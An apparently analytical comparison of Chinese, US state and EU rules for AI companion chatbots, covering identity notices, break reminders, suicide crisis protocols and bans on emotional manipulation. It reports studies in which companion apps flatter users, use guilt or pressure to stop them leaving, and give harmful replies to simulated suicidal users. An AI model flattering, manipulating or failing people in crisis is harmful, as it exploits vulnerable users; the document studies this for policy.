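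Washington's HB 2225 requires the same notice for all users at the start and every three hours, and at least every hour for minors. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, even when a user asks, and from producing anything that conflicts with the notice. According to Gluck, this duty is in section 4, which contains the rules for minors, so it may not protect adults.

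Most other states follow one of these patterns. According to MultiState's June 2026 review, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island require reminders every three hours for all users, as New York does. Connecticut has the same split between adults and minors as Washington. Idaho and Nebraska require the recurring reminder only for minors.

### Who gets a break reminder

New York and Washington do not require operators to suggest a break. New York's governor described the recurring identity notice as a way to "interrupt extended use", in an announcement published in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. The notice briefly interrupts the conversation, but the statute only requires it to state that the user is not talking to a human.

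Oregon follows California in requiring a break reminder for minors every three hours. In both states, the reminder must also repeat that the chatbot is not human. California's SB 243 requires the reminder "by default", which may mean that the user can turn it off.

These duties depend on what the operator knows about the user's age. California's applies only if the operator knows the user is a minor. Oregon's also applies if the operator has reason to believe the user is a minor. Gluck says this probably obliges companies to act on signs in a user's behaviour. Washington's hourly notice applies if the operator knows the user is a minor or if the chatbot is "directed to minors", a term the law does not define. Gluck expects some operators to avoid the problem by showing hourly notices to everyone, including adults.

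Gluck points out that California's law does not define a "continuing" interaction or specify how long a pause must be to restart the three hours. China's "continuous use" has the same problem. If a ten-minute break resets the timer, someone could spend most of a day with a companion and never receive a reminder. Even with a stricter definition, a person who talks for fifty minutes on six separate occasions gets no two-hour or three-hour reminder, because all these timers measure single sessions rather than total daily use.

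### California's rules for minors after 2026

California has already decided to replace its three-hour rule. SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, deletes all of SB 243's special duties towards users known to be minors, including the identity notice and the break reminder. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives the full text. The new duties start on 1 July 2027, but the deletion has no specified start date, so under California's usual rule it would take effect on 1 January 2027.

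If so, SB 243's reminders for minors will end six months before their replacements take effect. Until July, the amended section would require an identity notice for a child only where it would require one for an adult. Operators may well keep the old reminders running, especially if they also serve states that require them. Lawmakers may have overlooked the gap, since nothing in the bill suggests that they wanted children to have less protection for half a year.

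From July, operators that admit children must give them an identity notice in suitable language, repeat it "periodically" during long interactions, and provide usage reminders. The law sets no interval for the repeated notices or the reminders, so operators have more freedom over timing than under SB 243. But SB 1119 adds default limits on how long a child can chat, which makes the reminders less important.

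The law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging a child from taking breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return frequently, or claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion. SB 243 had no such rule, so a character could respond to a break reminder by begging the child not to go.

Some adults will see these notices as well. An operator that does not determine its users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone.

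### Article 50(1) of the AI Act

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) confirms that the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, did not change the requirement's starting date of 2 August 2026.

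One exception applies if the artificial nature of the interaction is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Californian test is similar, but it requires operators to notify adults only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person, whereas Europe requires providers to notify everyone unless the truth is obvious. If a reasonable person would be unsure, Europe requires a notice and California arguably does not.

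A company selling an "AI girlfriend" could argue that its product also falls under the European exception for obvious cases. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI companions and robotic companion pets among the systems that Article 50(1) covers, but being listed does not rule out the exception. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Still, a short notice is so easy to add that relying on the exception would be an odd risk for a provider to take.

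Under the guidelines, an interaction counts even if the AI starts it, so a companion that sends the first message needs to identify itself as an AI. Free and open-source systems are not exempt. A company that retrains an existing system and releases it under its own name becomes a provider with its own duty to inform users.

The guidelines are more specific about the form of the notice than any of the American statutes. A greeting or a plain label such as "You are interacting with an AI system" is acceptable. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough on its own, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant" or stating only that the service uses large language models. Providers whose products may reach the general public must also take account of children, old people and people with disabilities, and notices that children may see must be easy for them to understand.

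Article 50(1) has no equivalent of the American three-hour timer. The European Commission recommends a permanent on-screen badge where the context and risks justify one, and periodic spoken reminders in longer voice conversations. The article does not require break reminders for adults or children.

### Four hours without a pause

The table sets out the notices in each law. Oregon's and Washington's rules start on 1 January 2027.

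| Law | Notice that the user is talking to AI | Reminder about breaks or time |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese draft | All users: prominent notice, plus pop-ups at first use, at each new login and on signs of dependence | All users: prompt to pause after two hours |
| Chinese final measures | All users: notice, plus a pop-up on signs of dependence | All users: reminder of time spent, every two hours |
| California, SB 243 | Adults: only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person. Known minors: always, repeated every three hours | Known minors: every three hours |
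| California, SB 1119, from 1 July 2027 | Children: notice, repeated periodically | Children: usage reminders, no fixed interval |
| Oregon | Adults: only if a reasonable person would think it human. Known or suspected minors: always, repeated every three hours | Known or suspected minors: every three hours |
| Washington | Adults: at the start and every three hours. Minors: at the start and every hour | None |
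| New York | All users: at the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours | None |
| AI Act | All users: by the first interaction, unless obvious | None |

Suppose an adult and a 15-year-old each open an account with a companion app and chat for four hours without a pause. The app openly describes itself as AI, the operator knows the teenager's age, and neither user shows signs of dependence. The teenager chats with a study-companion character, because China's final measures do not allow virtual partners or relatives for minors.

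Under the final Chinese measures, an adult and a teenager both learn at some point that they are talking to AI. Both get a reminder of the time after two hours, and another after four if they continue. The teenager may also see reality reminders or reach a time limit, depending on the minor mode settings. Under the draft, both would also have seen a pop-up when they opened their accounts, and the two-hour message would have told them to pause.

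Under California's SB 243, an adult who chats for four hours may see no notice or reminder. A teenager who chats for the same time is told that the chatbot is a machine and, after three hours, gets a message recommending a break and repeating that the chatbot is not human. Oregon's law has the same results as California's for both users.

Under New York's law, each user gets two notices, one at the start and one after three hours. In Washington, the adult also gets two, but the teenager gets five, one at the start and one after each full hour of the conversation. None of these notices has to mention a break.

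In the EU, the app gives both users one notice, at or before the first message, unless it can rely on the exception for cases where it is obvious that the user is talking to a machine. The teenager's notice should be easy for a child to understand.

After July 2027, the default settings would end the California teenager's session after one hour instead of letting it run for four. Only a linked parent account could lift that limit.

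Adults therefore have a right to a time reminder only in China. The American laws in the table treat long sessions as a problem for children, and require at most that adults know they are talking to a machine.

### Whether the notices can work

The case for identity notices assumes that people will act on the information. The European Commission, following the AI Act's recitals, expects people who know they are talking to AI to make informed decisions about its answers, adjust how far they trust it and avoid relying on it too much. This argument is convincing where someone might otherwise be deceived, for instance by a bot on a social network that poses as a stranger looking for friendship.

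The argument that disclosure helps users make informed decisions is less convincing for companion apps, where most users chose the product because it was an AI companion and already know they are talking to a machine. If a notice affects them, it must do so by briefly breaking their immersion and reminding them of something they have stopped thinking about. That might be valuable in a long emotional conversation, but evidence that labels help people recognise an unfamiliar bot would not show that notices have this effect.

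Notices may become less effective with repetition. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", where people stop noticing a message they have seen too often, and advises providers to fit their notices to the context. It gives no figures on how quickly this happens. If it happens quickly, Washington's hourly notices could achieve less than New York's, which appear every three hours, and a teenager who talks to a companion every evening would soon dismiss the notices without reading them.

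China's final measures partly avoid this problem by reserving the identity pop-up for users who show signs of dependence. Users are more likely to notice a rare message. None of the American or European rules in the table ties an identity notice to the user's condition. However, dependent users almost certainly know already that AI generates the replies, so a reminder is unlikely to end their dependence.

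The reminder could harm some people. Lonely users who turn to a companion because nobody else is available may take it as a reminder that they are alone. The timing makes this worse, because a long conversation often means the user is having a bad night, and a timer goes off regardless of what they have just confided. The Chinese pop-up carries the greatest risk of this because it singles out the most attached users.

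This objection has reasonable answers. Saying nothing can also do harm if it lets someone grow more attached to software that cannot return the attachment, and a brief disappointment may be better than a deeper one later. Providers can also word the notice kindly and suggest contacting a friend, but most of the laws prescribe only the fact that the notice must convey, so they don't require either. The objection is strongest against frequent, blunt notices to adults who already know they are talking to a machine, and it hardly applies to a single notice at the start.

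Break reminders depend on self-control when the user has least of it, and the user can ignore them without consequence. China limits how long children can play video games instead of relying on reminders. California has now moved in the same direction with its default session limits, which suggests that legislators did not trust a reminder every three hours to protect children. For adults, a reminder has the advantage of leaving the decision to them. A compulsory limit would be much more intrusive, and neither version of the Chinese measures imposes one on adults.

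What the companion says next can weaken a reminder's effect. SB 1119's rule against discouraging breaks addresses this directly, but only for children and for adults whose age the operator has not determined. China's final measures forbid providers from prolonging the interaction to stop a user from leaving, but that protection starts when the user asks to leave, so it does not clearly cover a character that sounds hurt when the two-hour reminder appears.

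Neither the Chinese texts nor the California and New York statutes cite trials showing that the notices they require change behaviour. Statutes seldom cite research, so legislators may still have had such evidence. A useful trial would randomly assign users of companion chatbots to see reminders or not, and would measure loneliness and distress as well as time spent, because time alone would not show whether reminders harm lonely users.

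The laws themselves will produce some relevant data. By January 2029, California's larger operators must have an independent audit, with a report that documents how they tested whether their measures to protect children work. From 2028, operators that admit children must also test with children and parents whether people can find and use the safety features. In China, a provider's safety assessment must examine usage time, among other things. With detailed enough records, a regulator there could compare how many conversations end just before and just after the two-hour mark. That would show whether people stop when the reminder appears, but not whether they return soon afterwards.

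## What a chatbot must do when a user talks of suicide

Identity notices and break reminders deal with ordinary use. China and about a dozen American states also require a crisis protocol, a set procedure for detecting and responding to talk of suicide or self-harm. All these protocols direct the user to help, but the Chinese rules also involve other people.

### How the draft's response escalated

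Article 11 of the draft began by requiring providers to be able to recognise a user's state and assess their emotions and dependence on the service, while protecting privacy. When providers found extreme emotions or addiction, they had to intervene with "necessary measures", which the article did not define.

Once a provider detected a high-risk tendency that threatened the user's life, health or property, the chatbot had to send text comforting the user and encouraging them to seek help. It also had to offer ways of getting professional assistance. Providers had to write templates for these replies in advance. Templates ensure that every user gets wording that somebody has checked, whereas a language model's own replies vary. But stock text can feel dismissive in the middle of an intimate conversation.

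If a user clearly stated an intention to carry out suicide or self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation, and the provider had to act promptly to reach the user's guardian or emergency contact. Someone who wrote only that life felt pointless would therefore probably have received the template instead of a human reply. The article set no deadline for the employee to step in and no training requirements.

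Under the Chinese text, the takeover applied to any user who clearly expressed suicidal intent. The law firm William Fry described it this way, but Sixth Tone, an English-language news outlet in Shanghai, described it as a protection for minors and older users. Only the registration rule singled out those groups, requiring them to give the details of a guardian or emergency contact when they signed up. A 40-year-old could register without naming anyone, so the provider might have had nobody to call.

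The CAC intended to check how this worked in practice. Article 22 required a provider's safety assessment to cover how the provider identified high-risk users, handled emergencies and carried out human takeovers.

Article 23 of the draft was harsher in tone. If a provider found that a user presented a "major safety hazard", it had to restrict the user's functions or suspend or end the service for that user, keep records, and report to the authorities. The article did not define the hazard or mention suicide. Since Article 11 already had a procedure for suicidal users, the CAC may have had other dangers in mind, such as users planning crimes. But the wording could also cover a suicidal user. On that reading, someone who confided a suicide plan could have lost access to the companion and been reported to the authorities, which would have given users a strong reason to hide such plans.

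### What the final measures changed

The final measures no longer require human takeover or reply templates. Under Article 13 in City-Yuwa's translation, a chatbot must respond to extreme emotional swings with content that calms the user and encourages them to seek help. If the user clearly indicates suicide, self-harm or another extreme threat to life or health, the provider must intervene with necessary measures, such as providing assistance, and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. An employee may still step in, but the provider can choose other measures. The safety assessment now covers "intervention management" instead of human takeover.

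The duty to contact someone also applies when a user faces or has suffered a major financial loss. This could help the victim of a continuing scam, whose family might stop the next payment. It could also lead a provider to tell an adult's relatives about a bad investment that the adult wanted to keep private. The article does not distinguish between the two cases.

The five agencies dropped the takeover but widened the collection of contact details. Article 12 requires providers to have a service agreement with users and to ask them for necessary information, such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. This applies to users in general, so the 40-year-old should now have a contact on file. The measures do not specify whether a provider must verify the telephone number or turn away someone who has nobody to name. Isolated people, who are among the most likely to use a companion app,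 are also the least likely to have a contact.

Article 24 of the final measures replaced the rule on hazardous users with one on hazardous services. A provider that finds a major safety risk in its service must keep records and take measures such as restricting functions or suspending the service. The article does not require providers to report users to the authorities, so a suicidal message no longer risks triggering a report under the companion rules. Other Chinese laws may still require reports in particular cases.

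### What American states require

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* reports that nearly a dozen US states now require operators to detect suicidal or self-harm content and connect users to crisis services. The usual referral is to 988, the national suicide and crisis line. None of the four laws compared here requires the operator to contact a relative.

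New York has the simplest rule. Section 1701 of its General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025) requires a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers the user to a crisis service such as 988.

California also requires operators to disclose how they handle talk of suicide. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing content on suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service, and operators must publish its details online. From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referral notices they issued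 in the previous calendar year and what protocols they have for handling suicidal ideation. The office will publish data from these reports.

SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but names no method. The requirement appears in the section on annual reports, so it is unclear whether it also applies to detection during a conversation. Clinicians assess suicide risk with established tools such as the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, but that scale relies on set questions, and a companion chatbot has to work from whatever the user writes.

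The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is more exact about the response. It requires evidence-based methods for detecting suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent. The chatbot must then refer the user to 988, with contact information and a link. If the operator has identified the user as under 25, the chatbot may instead offer a youth line staffed by peers. If the user continues to express such thoughts after the referral, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention", which the operator must design using clinical best practices and expertise. Gluck points out that the law does not define "additional intervention", so it is unclear whether operators must take a more active role than offering resources.

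Washington's law starts on the same day and covers more kinds of harm. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to use reasonable methods to identify expressions of self-harm, including eating disorders. Gluck warns that operators may struggle to tell harmful talk about food from ordinary health questions. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm or describing how to do it. The response that refers a user to help may be "automated or human-mediated", so human involvement is optional.

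Oregon and Washington also require operators to publish their protocols and the number of referrals. These counts will be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean that an app has many suicidal users, detects them well, or flags harmless remarks. California's reports cannot resolve this, because SB 243 limits them to the listed items, which do not include missed cases or whether users sought help after a referral.

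The editorial *When Compliance Is Not Safety* argues more broadly that current regulation, including SB 243, rewards documentation over demonstrated safety, and that a distressed teenager's safety depends on how the chatbot behaves. This is a fair criticism of California's crisis rule. It applies less to Oregon and Washington, which specify more of the required response, but neither state requires an operator to prove before release that its protocol works.

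### Whether EU law requires a crisis response

No EU law in force expressly requires a companion app to detect suicidal users or refer them to help. The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques might apply to a chatbot that pushed a vulnerable person towards self-harm, but failing to notice a suicidal message is not manipulation.

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce serious risks to users' mental well-being. A crisis protocol would be one way to do so, but the Act does not require one, and most companion apps are too small for the duty to apply. Article 18 requires hosting services to alert the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life, but it does not provide a procedure for suicidal users.

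The EU KIDS Act is still only a proposal, and the Commission is still gathering evidence. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim et al., 2026) notes that the Commission's Joint Research Centre began studying young people's use of chatbots in July 2026.

### An adult writes that they will kill themselves tonight

Suppose a 40-year-old sends this message to a companion app that meets each law's definition, and that Oregon's law has taken effect. The table shows what each law expressly requires.

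| Law | What the user must receive | Must a human join? | Whom must the company contact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese draft | Prepared comforting text and ways to get professional help | Yes, by taking over the conversation | Guardian or emergency contact |
| Chinese final measures | Calming content, encouragement to seek help, and assistance | No | Guardian or emergency contact |
| California | Referral to a crisis service | No | Nobody |
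| Oregon | Referral to 988 with contact information and a link; further intervention if the user persists | No | Nobody |
| EU law | No specific crisis response | No | Nobody |

Under the draft, the app would have needed an employee on duty at that hour. That employee might have been the only person to respond, because the user did not have to name a contact at registration. Under the final measures, the provider should have a contact for the user, but that person could be asleep or live in another city. Neither Chinese text expressly requires the provider to call an ambulance or the police, although the "necessary measures" in the final version could include doing so.

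In California, the operator meets the referral requirement by showing the notice. If the user replies that they do not want to call anyone, the law requires no further referral step, though the chatbot must still avoid producing suicide content. In Oregon, the same reply could lead to the additional intervention if the user again expresses suicidal thoughts. The operator might have the chatbot ask whether the user is safe right now or offer to connect them to a counsellor.

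In the EU, a chatbot's response to a user who talks of suicide depends on the company's own policy. Many companies would offer a crisis line without being required to, if only because bereaved families have sued chatbot makers.

### How well chatbots respond in tests

All these rules depend on software being able to recognise a suicidal user and respond well. Researchers test this ability mainly with simulated users, because experiments on people in a real crisis would be unethical.

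Liao and colleagues, most of whom work at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, ran the most direct comparison of companion apps and general assistants. An AI system played six fictional people in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. In half of them the person had suicidal thoughts but no plan, and in the other half the person was planning suicide. Another AI model marked harmful behaviour in the chatbots' replies, such as agreeing that the person's situation was hopeless or helping to advance a plan. The table shows how often a conversation contained at least five instances of such behaviour.

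| System | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion apps also rarely referred users to help. Liao and colleagues reported crisis-referral coverage of 5.4% for these apps and 82.9% for the general assistants. Referral is the only response that all four American laws require. California's law was already in force when the team collected its data, between May and July 2026. But the fictional users were Singaporean, and an operator may behave differently towards users in a state that regulates it, so the results do not show that either company broke Californian law.

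The Character.AI characters fully recognised the risk in 61.7% to 88.3% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 16.7% to 28.3% of those about a plan, where the danger is greater. China's draft rules require a provider to contact someone when a user clearly indicates suicide, so a provider with detection this weak would often fail to do so. Some of the drop may be due to the AI judge reacting differently to more explicit conversations.

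Recognising a crisis did not guarantee a safe reply either. Grok fully recognised the crisis in 85.0% of its conversations but had one of the highest rates of harm. Such a system would do well under a law that only requires detection.

General assistants have a different weakness. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. The clinicians also set criteria for a good reply and weighted them by importance. The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%. Clinicians' own reference replies scored 98.7%, but the clinicians had revised them using the criteria, so a counsellor in a live chat might score lower.

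The models seldom said anything harmful, but they more often failed to act after recognising a crisis. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified. In most of these conversations the model still offered some route to a human, but in 5.5% it never did. The median model met 70.3% of the criteria on practical resources but only 46.0% of those on calming the situation.

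Long conversations, which companion users tend to have, may be harder still. Rein and colleagues had testers try to make one Google model misbehave over about 40 exchanges. In 18 of 20 attempts, the testers recorded at least one violation, most often the model flattering or agreeing with the user to keep up the rapport. These were deliberate attacks on a single model, so they do not show how often violations occur in ordinary long chats.

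In other tests, models did best when the user was explicit. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 2,000 messages from 12 public datasets and found that several were generally reliable when users disclosed a crisis openly, though significant risks remained. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that chatbots also responded better when simulated teenagers made direct statements. It also describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which a chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time to a fictional 13-year-old struggling with self-harm.

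The same model can also behave differently in different products. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions about suicide to five models, 100 times each through the public app and 100 times each through the direct connection that developers use. For the questions that clinicians rated most dangerous to answer, the models gave a direct answer 4.6% of the time in the apps and 24.8% of the time through the developer connection. A small company that builds a companion on a well-known model therefore cannot assume that it gets the protections of that model's public app. The developer test used no added instructions, and Cantor and colleagues expect products with their own instructions to fall between the two results.

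*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* found content policies on self-harm at all 10 general assistants but at only 7 of 15 companion services. Laws that require companies to publish a protocol should at least close this gap.

The results also reveal a problem with California's wording. SB 243 refers to preventing suicide "content" and requires annual reports to describe protocols that prohibit chatbot responses about suicidal ideation. A cautious operator might therefore have the chatbot refuse to discuss suicide and give a telephone number instead. Rein and colleagues argue that refusal is the wrong goal and that a person in crisis needs a substantive, supportive reply. Oregon's text fits this view better because it prohibits only content that encourages suicide or self-harm.

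### Whether a person should step in

If automated replies are this uneven, the draft's requirement that a human step in seems reasonable. Singer and Sheehan call the instinct understandable but report an objection from Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law. He argues that users who think a sensitive conversation is private may be shocked to find another person in it, which could make the crisis worse.

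The objection is persuasive, since many people confide in a chatbot because nobody is there to judge them. Providers could reduce the shock by warning users in advance that an employee may step in, but some users would then stop mentioning suicide, and the provider would lose the chance to help them. Asking for permission at the time would be gentler, although a person in immediate danger might refuse.

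Staffing is the practical difficulty. Zhao Wenya, a lawyer at the Beijing Ocean Law Firm, told Sixth Tone that the draft's "very strict" safety obligations would be hard to implement. Character.AI reported more than 20 million monthly users by 2024. If one in a thousand of them stated a suicide plan once a month, a rule requiring a human to take over the conversation would mean about 670 interventions a day, not counting false alarms. The true rate could be higher or lower. Each conversation might last an hour, and untrained moderators hired to cope with the load could do more harm than a good template response.

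Privacy is a concern even when no human takes over the conversation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that operators may have to monitor conversations to find suicidal users, and may therefore process and keep sensitive mental health information. Both Chinese versions require providers to protect privacy while they do this, but neither limits how long they may keep a risk assessment. Under the final measures, providers also collect the personal details of emergency contacts, who may not know that an app has their number.

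Contacting a relative can also put the user in danger. A teenager may be suicidal because a parent is violent, and a call to that parent could lead to punishment or more abuse. An adult may have named a partner as the emergency contact before the partner became abusive. The final measures make no exception for such cases and do not specify how much of the conversation the provider may reveal. Parental alerts in other laws carry a similar risk. A safer rule would let the provider use another contact or a child protection service when the conversation suggests abuse at home.

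There is still a good case for human contact. A chatbot that displays a telephone number gets no confirmation that the user has called it. A trained person can ask follow-up questions and judge how immediate the danger is, and a relative nearby can go to the user's home. Strangers already intervene in China, where volunteers use software to find suicidal comments on the social network Weibo and then write privately to the people who posted them.

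The Oregon crisis charity Lines for Life campaigned for the state's law. Its *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* describes the lack of crisis safeguards on these apps as a public health problem. The charity runs a youth line of the kind the law allows chatbots to recommend, so it has experience of such calls and an interest in the result. Referral to such a line avoids much of Daum's objection, because the user decides whether to contact the crisis worker and knows that a person will answer.

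China and the American states also differ in whom they trust to help. Xin Yanyan (辛艳艳, 2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compared the Chinese draft with the New York and California laws. In Xin's account, the American laws leave the relationship with a chatbot to the user's choice and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats the user as vulnerable and relies on the user's social ties for protection. The crisis rules fit this account well, since users in California get a number to call, while in China the app may call the user's family.

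The final measures dropped the requirement that a person take over the conversation but kept the call to a guardian or emergency contact. This removed the most expensive duty and made the rule easier for companies to carry out, but it left much of the work to families, and a frightened relative is no substitute for a trained crisis worker. Offering the user an immediate connection to a crisis worker, and calling a relative without the user's consent only when the danger is immediate, would keep most of the benefit with fewer of the risks. The final measures allow providers to offer that connection, but still require them to call the guardian or emergency contact even if the user accepts it.

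## Emotional dependence and manipulation

A crisis protocol helps only once someone is in danger, so the Chinese draft rules also try to prevent harm earlier by restricting designs that make people depend on a companion. These restrictions protect adults as well as children, which few Western laws attempt, but they rely on terms the rules don't define.

### Heavy use, dependence, addiction and manipulation

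The laws mix four different ideas:

- **Heavy use** is the amount of time someone spends with a companion.
- **Emotional dependence** means that someone relies on the companion to cope with their feelings and suffers without it.
- **Addiction** means that someone has lost control over their use and continues although it damages their sleep, work or relationships.
- **Manipulation** is something the product does, namely steering a person's decisions by weakening or bypassing their judgement.

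Heavy use, dependence, addiction and manipulation can each occur without the others. A novelist who spends five hours a day writing dialogue with a character is a heavy user but may not be dependent, while a widow who talks to a companion for ten minutes every night may be dependent without being addicted. A single guilt-inducing message can manipulate someone who is neither dependent nor addicted. People can also become dependent without being manipulated, because a companion is kind and always available.

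Neither Chinese text defines these terms. *Chenmi* (沉迷), which translators render as "addiction", comes from China's rules on video games. It can also mean being absorbed in something, so it is broader than a medical diagnosis. The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder, which normally requires a year of impaired control and continued play despite harm, but has no equivalent diagnosis for chatbots.

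In City-Yuwa's full translation, the two-hour reminder applies to anyone who passes two hours of use, so it is a rule about heavy use, not dependence. The law firm Latham & Watkins blurs the two by listing the reminder among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence.

### What the draft required for users of every age

Article 7 of the draft barred providers from making false promises that seriously affected users' behaviour and from offering services that damaged users' social relationships. Providers also could not harm users' dignity or mental health through emotional manipulation, or use algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to lead them into unreasonable decisions. The draft did not explain what an emotional trap was.

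Article 9 barred providers from designing products to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. They also had to be able to protect mental health, warn of dependence and guide users on "emotional boundaries".

A ban on making user dependence a goal is hard to enforce because few companies would put that goal in writing. A provider could say that it wanted satisfied customers who return often, and that dependence was a side effect. Internal documents might show otherwise, for example if a team tested which messages made lonely users stay longest.

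Article 11 required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, whatever the company's goals were. But it left a gap because it did not require providers to intervene until dependence became addiction. The specific response to dependence alone was the pop-up stating that AI had generated the content.

Xin considers the Chinese approach more protective but concedes that the draft contained no detailed rules against addiction. Companies would have had to decide what counted as a trap or a boundary.

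### The final ban on excessive catering

The final measures drop the draft's mention of emotional traps and its express duty to assess emotions and dependence. Instead, Article 8 prohibits catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. A separate item prohibits using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests. Duan and colleagues think this item could cover investment advice and improper pressure to spend money.

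"Catering" is close to what AI researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users. Duan and colleagues explain the concern behind the ban, which is that an always patient and positive companion may change what people expect of each other and weaken their social skills. Dong and Wang treat catering as a design choice. Providers tune their systems to favour replies that match a user's views and preferences, which keeps the user talking for longer.

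This concern has experimental support. Dong and Wang cite *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, in which Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with more than 1,600 participants, people who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again.

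That last result is a strong argument for regulation, because companies that follow their users' ratings will tend to build more flattering products. But the experiments measured intentions after brief exchanges, so they do not show that flattery ends friendships or causes lasting dependence.

The scope of the Chinese ban also depends on its grammar. In City-Yuwa's translation, the item reads as a sequence in which the provider caters excessively to the user, this induces dependence or addiction, and the user's real relationships suffer. If regulators must prove every step, the ban will rarely apply, and it may not protect isolated users at all, since they have few relationships to damage. If each part is a separate offence, any excessive flattery is unlawful, and many ordinary chatbots would have trouble complying. The first reading fits the sentence better.

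### Leaving the conversation

Article 18 of the draft required emotional companionship services to offer a convenient way to exit and prohibited them from obstructing users who wanted to leave. When a user asked to leave by using a button or keyword, the service had to stop promptly. Article 19 of the final measures, which covers every human-like interactive service, adds voice commands as a way to ask and bars providers from hindering an exit by continuing the interaction.

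In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and two colleagues examined 1,200 real farewells on six popular companion apps and found that the apps answered 37% of them with one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or neglecting the companion. Others pressed for an answer or hinted that the user would miss something by leaving.

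The team then tested such replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. Xin, summarising the study, notes that politeness also keeps people talking, since ignoring a direct question feels rude even when it comes from software.

The 14-fold figure is the largest effect the team found, and the difference is between a few extra messages and almost none. The experiments showed that these tactics delay people's departure, but were too short to show dependence. The tactics also made participants more likely to want to abandon the app, so a company that uses them may lose customers.

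Xin expects the Chinese exit rule to largely curb such tactics. This is plausible if a farewell counts as a request to leave. The final text allows exit by keyword and other means, so the better reading is that a clear goodbye is enough. On that reading, a companion that replies "Please don't leave me alone" would be continuing the interaction to keep the user from leaving. A provider could still argue that "I'm off to bed" is only conversation and that the user should press the exit button.

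However, the right applies to the end of a session. It does not explicitly cover a notification the next morning in which the companion complains of being lonely, or pressure on a user who wants to delete the account. The ban on emotional manipulation might cover such messages, but only if they lead to an unreasonable decision that harms the user's interests.

The exit right is compatible with the crisis rules. If a user states a suicide plan and then asks to leave, the provider can end the conversation and still call the emergency contact.

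### Oregon and Washington's lists for minors

Oregon and Washington list the techniques they prohibit, but protect only minors. Operators in both states must take reasonable measures against these techniques from 1 January 2027. The table compares the two states' lists, as Gluck sets them out, with China's final measures, which apply to users of every age.

| Technique | Oregon, minors | Washington, minors | Chinese final measures, all ages |
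|---|---|---|---|
| Variable rewards or affirmations to increase engagement | Banned | Not listed | Not named |
| Guilt or simulated distress when a user wants to leave | Banned | Banned | Banned if it obstructs exit |
| Prompts to return for emotional support | Not listed | Banned | Not named |
| Excessive praise to foster attachment or prolong use | Not listed | Banned | Probably "excessive catering" |
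| Encouraging isolation or exclusive reliance on the chatbot | Not listed | Banned | Covered if it induces dependence and damages relationships |
| Discouraging breaks | Not listed | Banned | Not named |
| Purchases presented as necessary to keep the relationship | Not listed | Banned | Covered if manipulation leads to a harmful, unreasonable decision |

Variable rewards, like those of a slot machine, keep people going because they cannot predict which attempt will be rewarded. A companion might reveal a secret or express affection after an unpredictable number of messages. Oregon also requires operators to prevent statements to minors that simulate emotional dependence on the user, so a character should not tell a child that it cannot cope without them.

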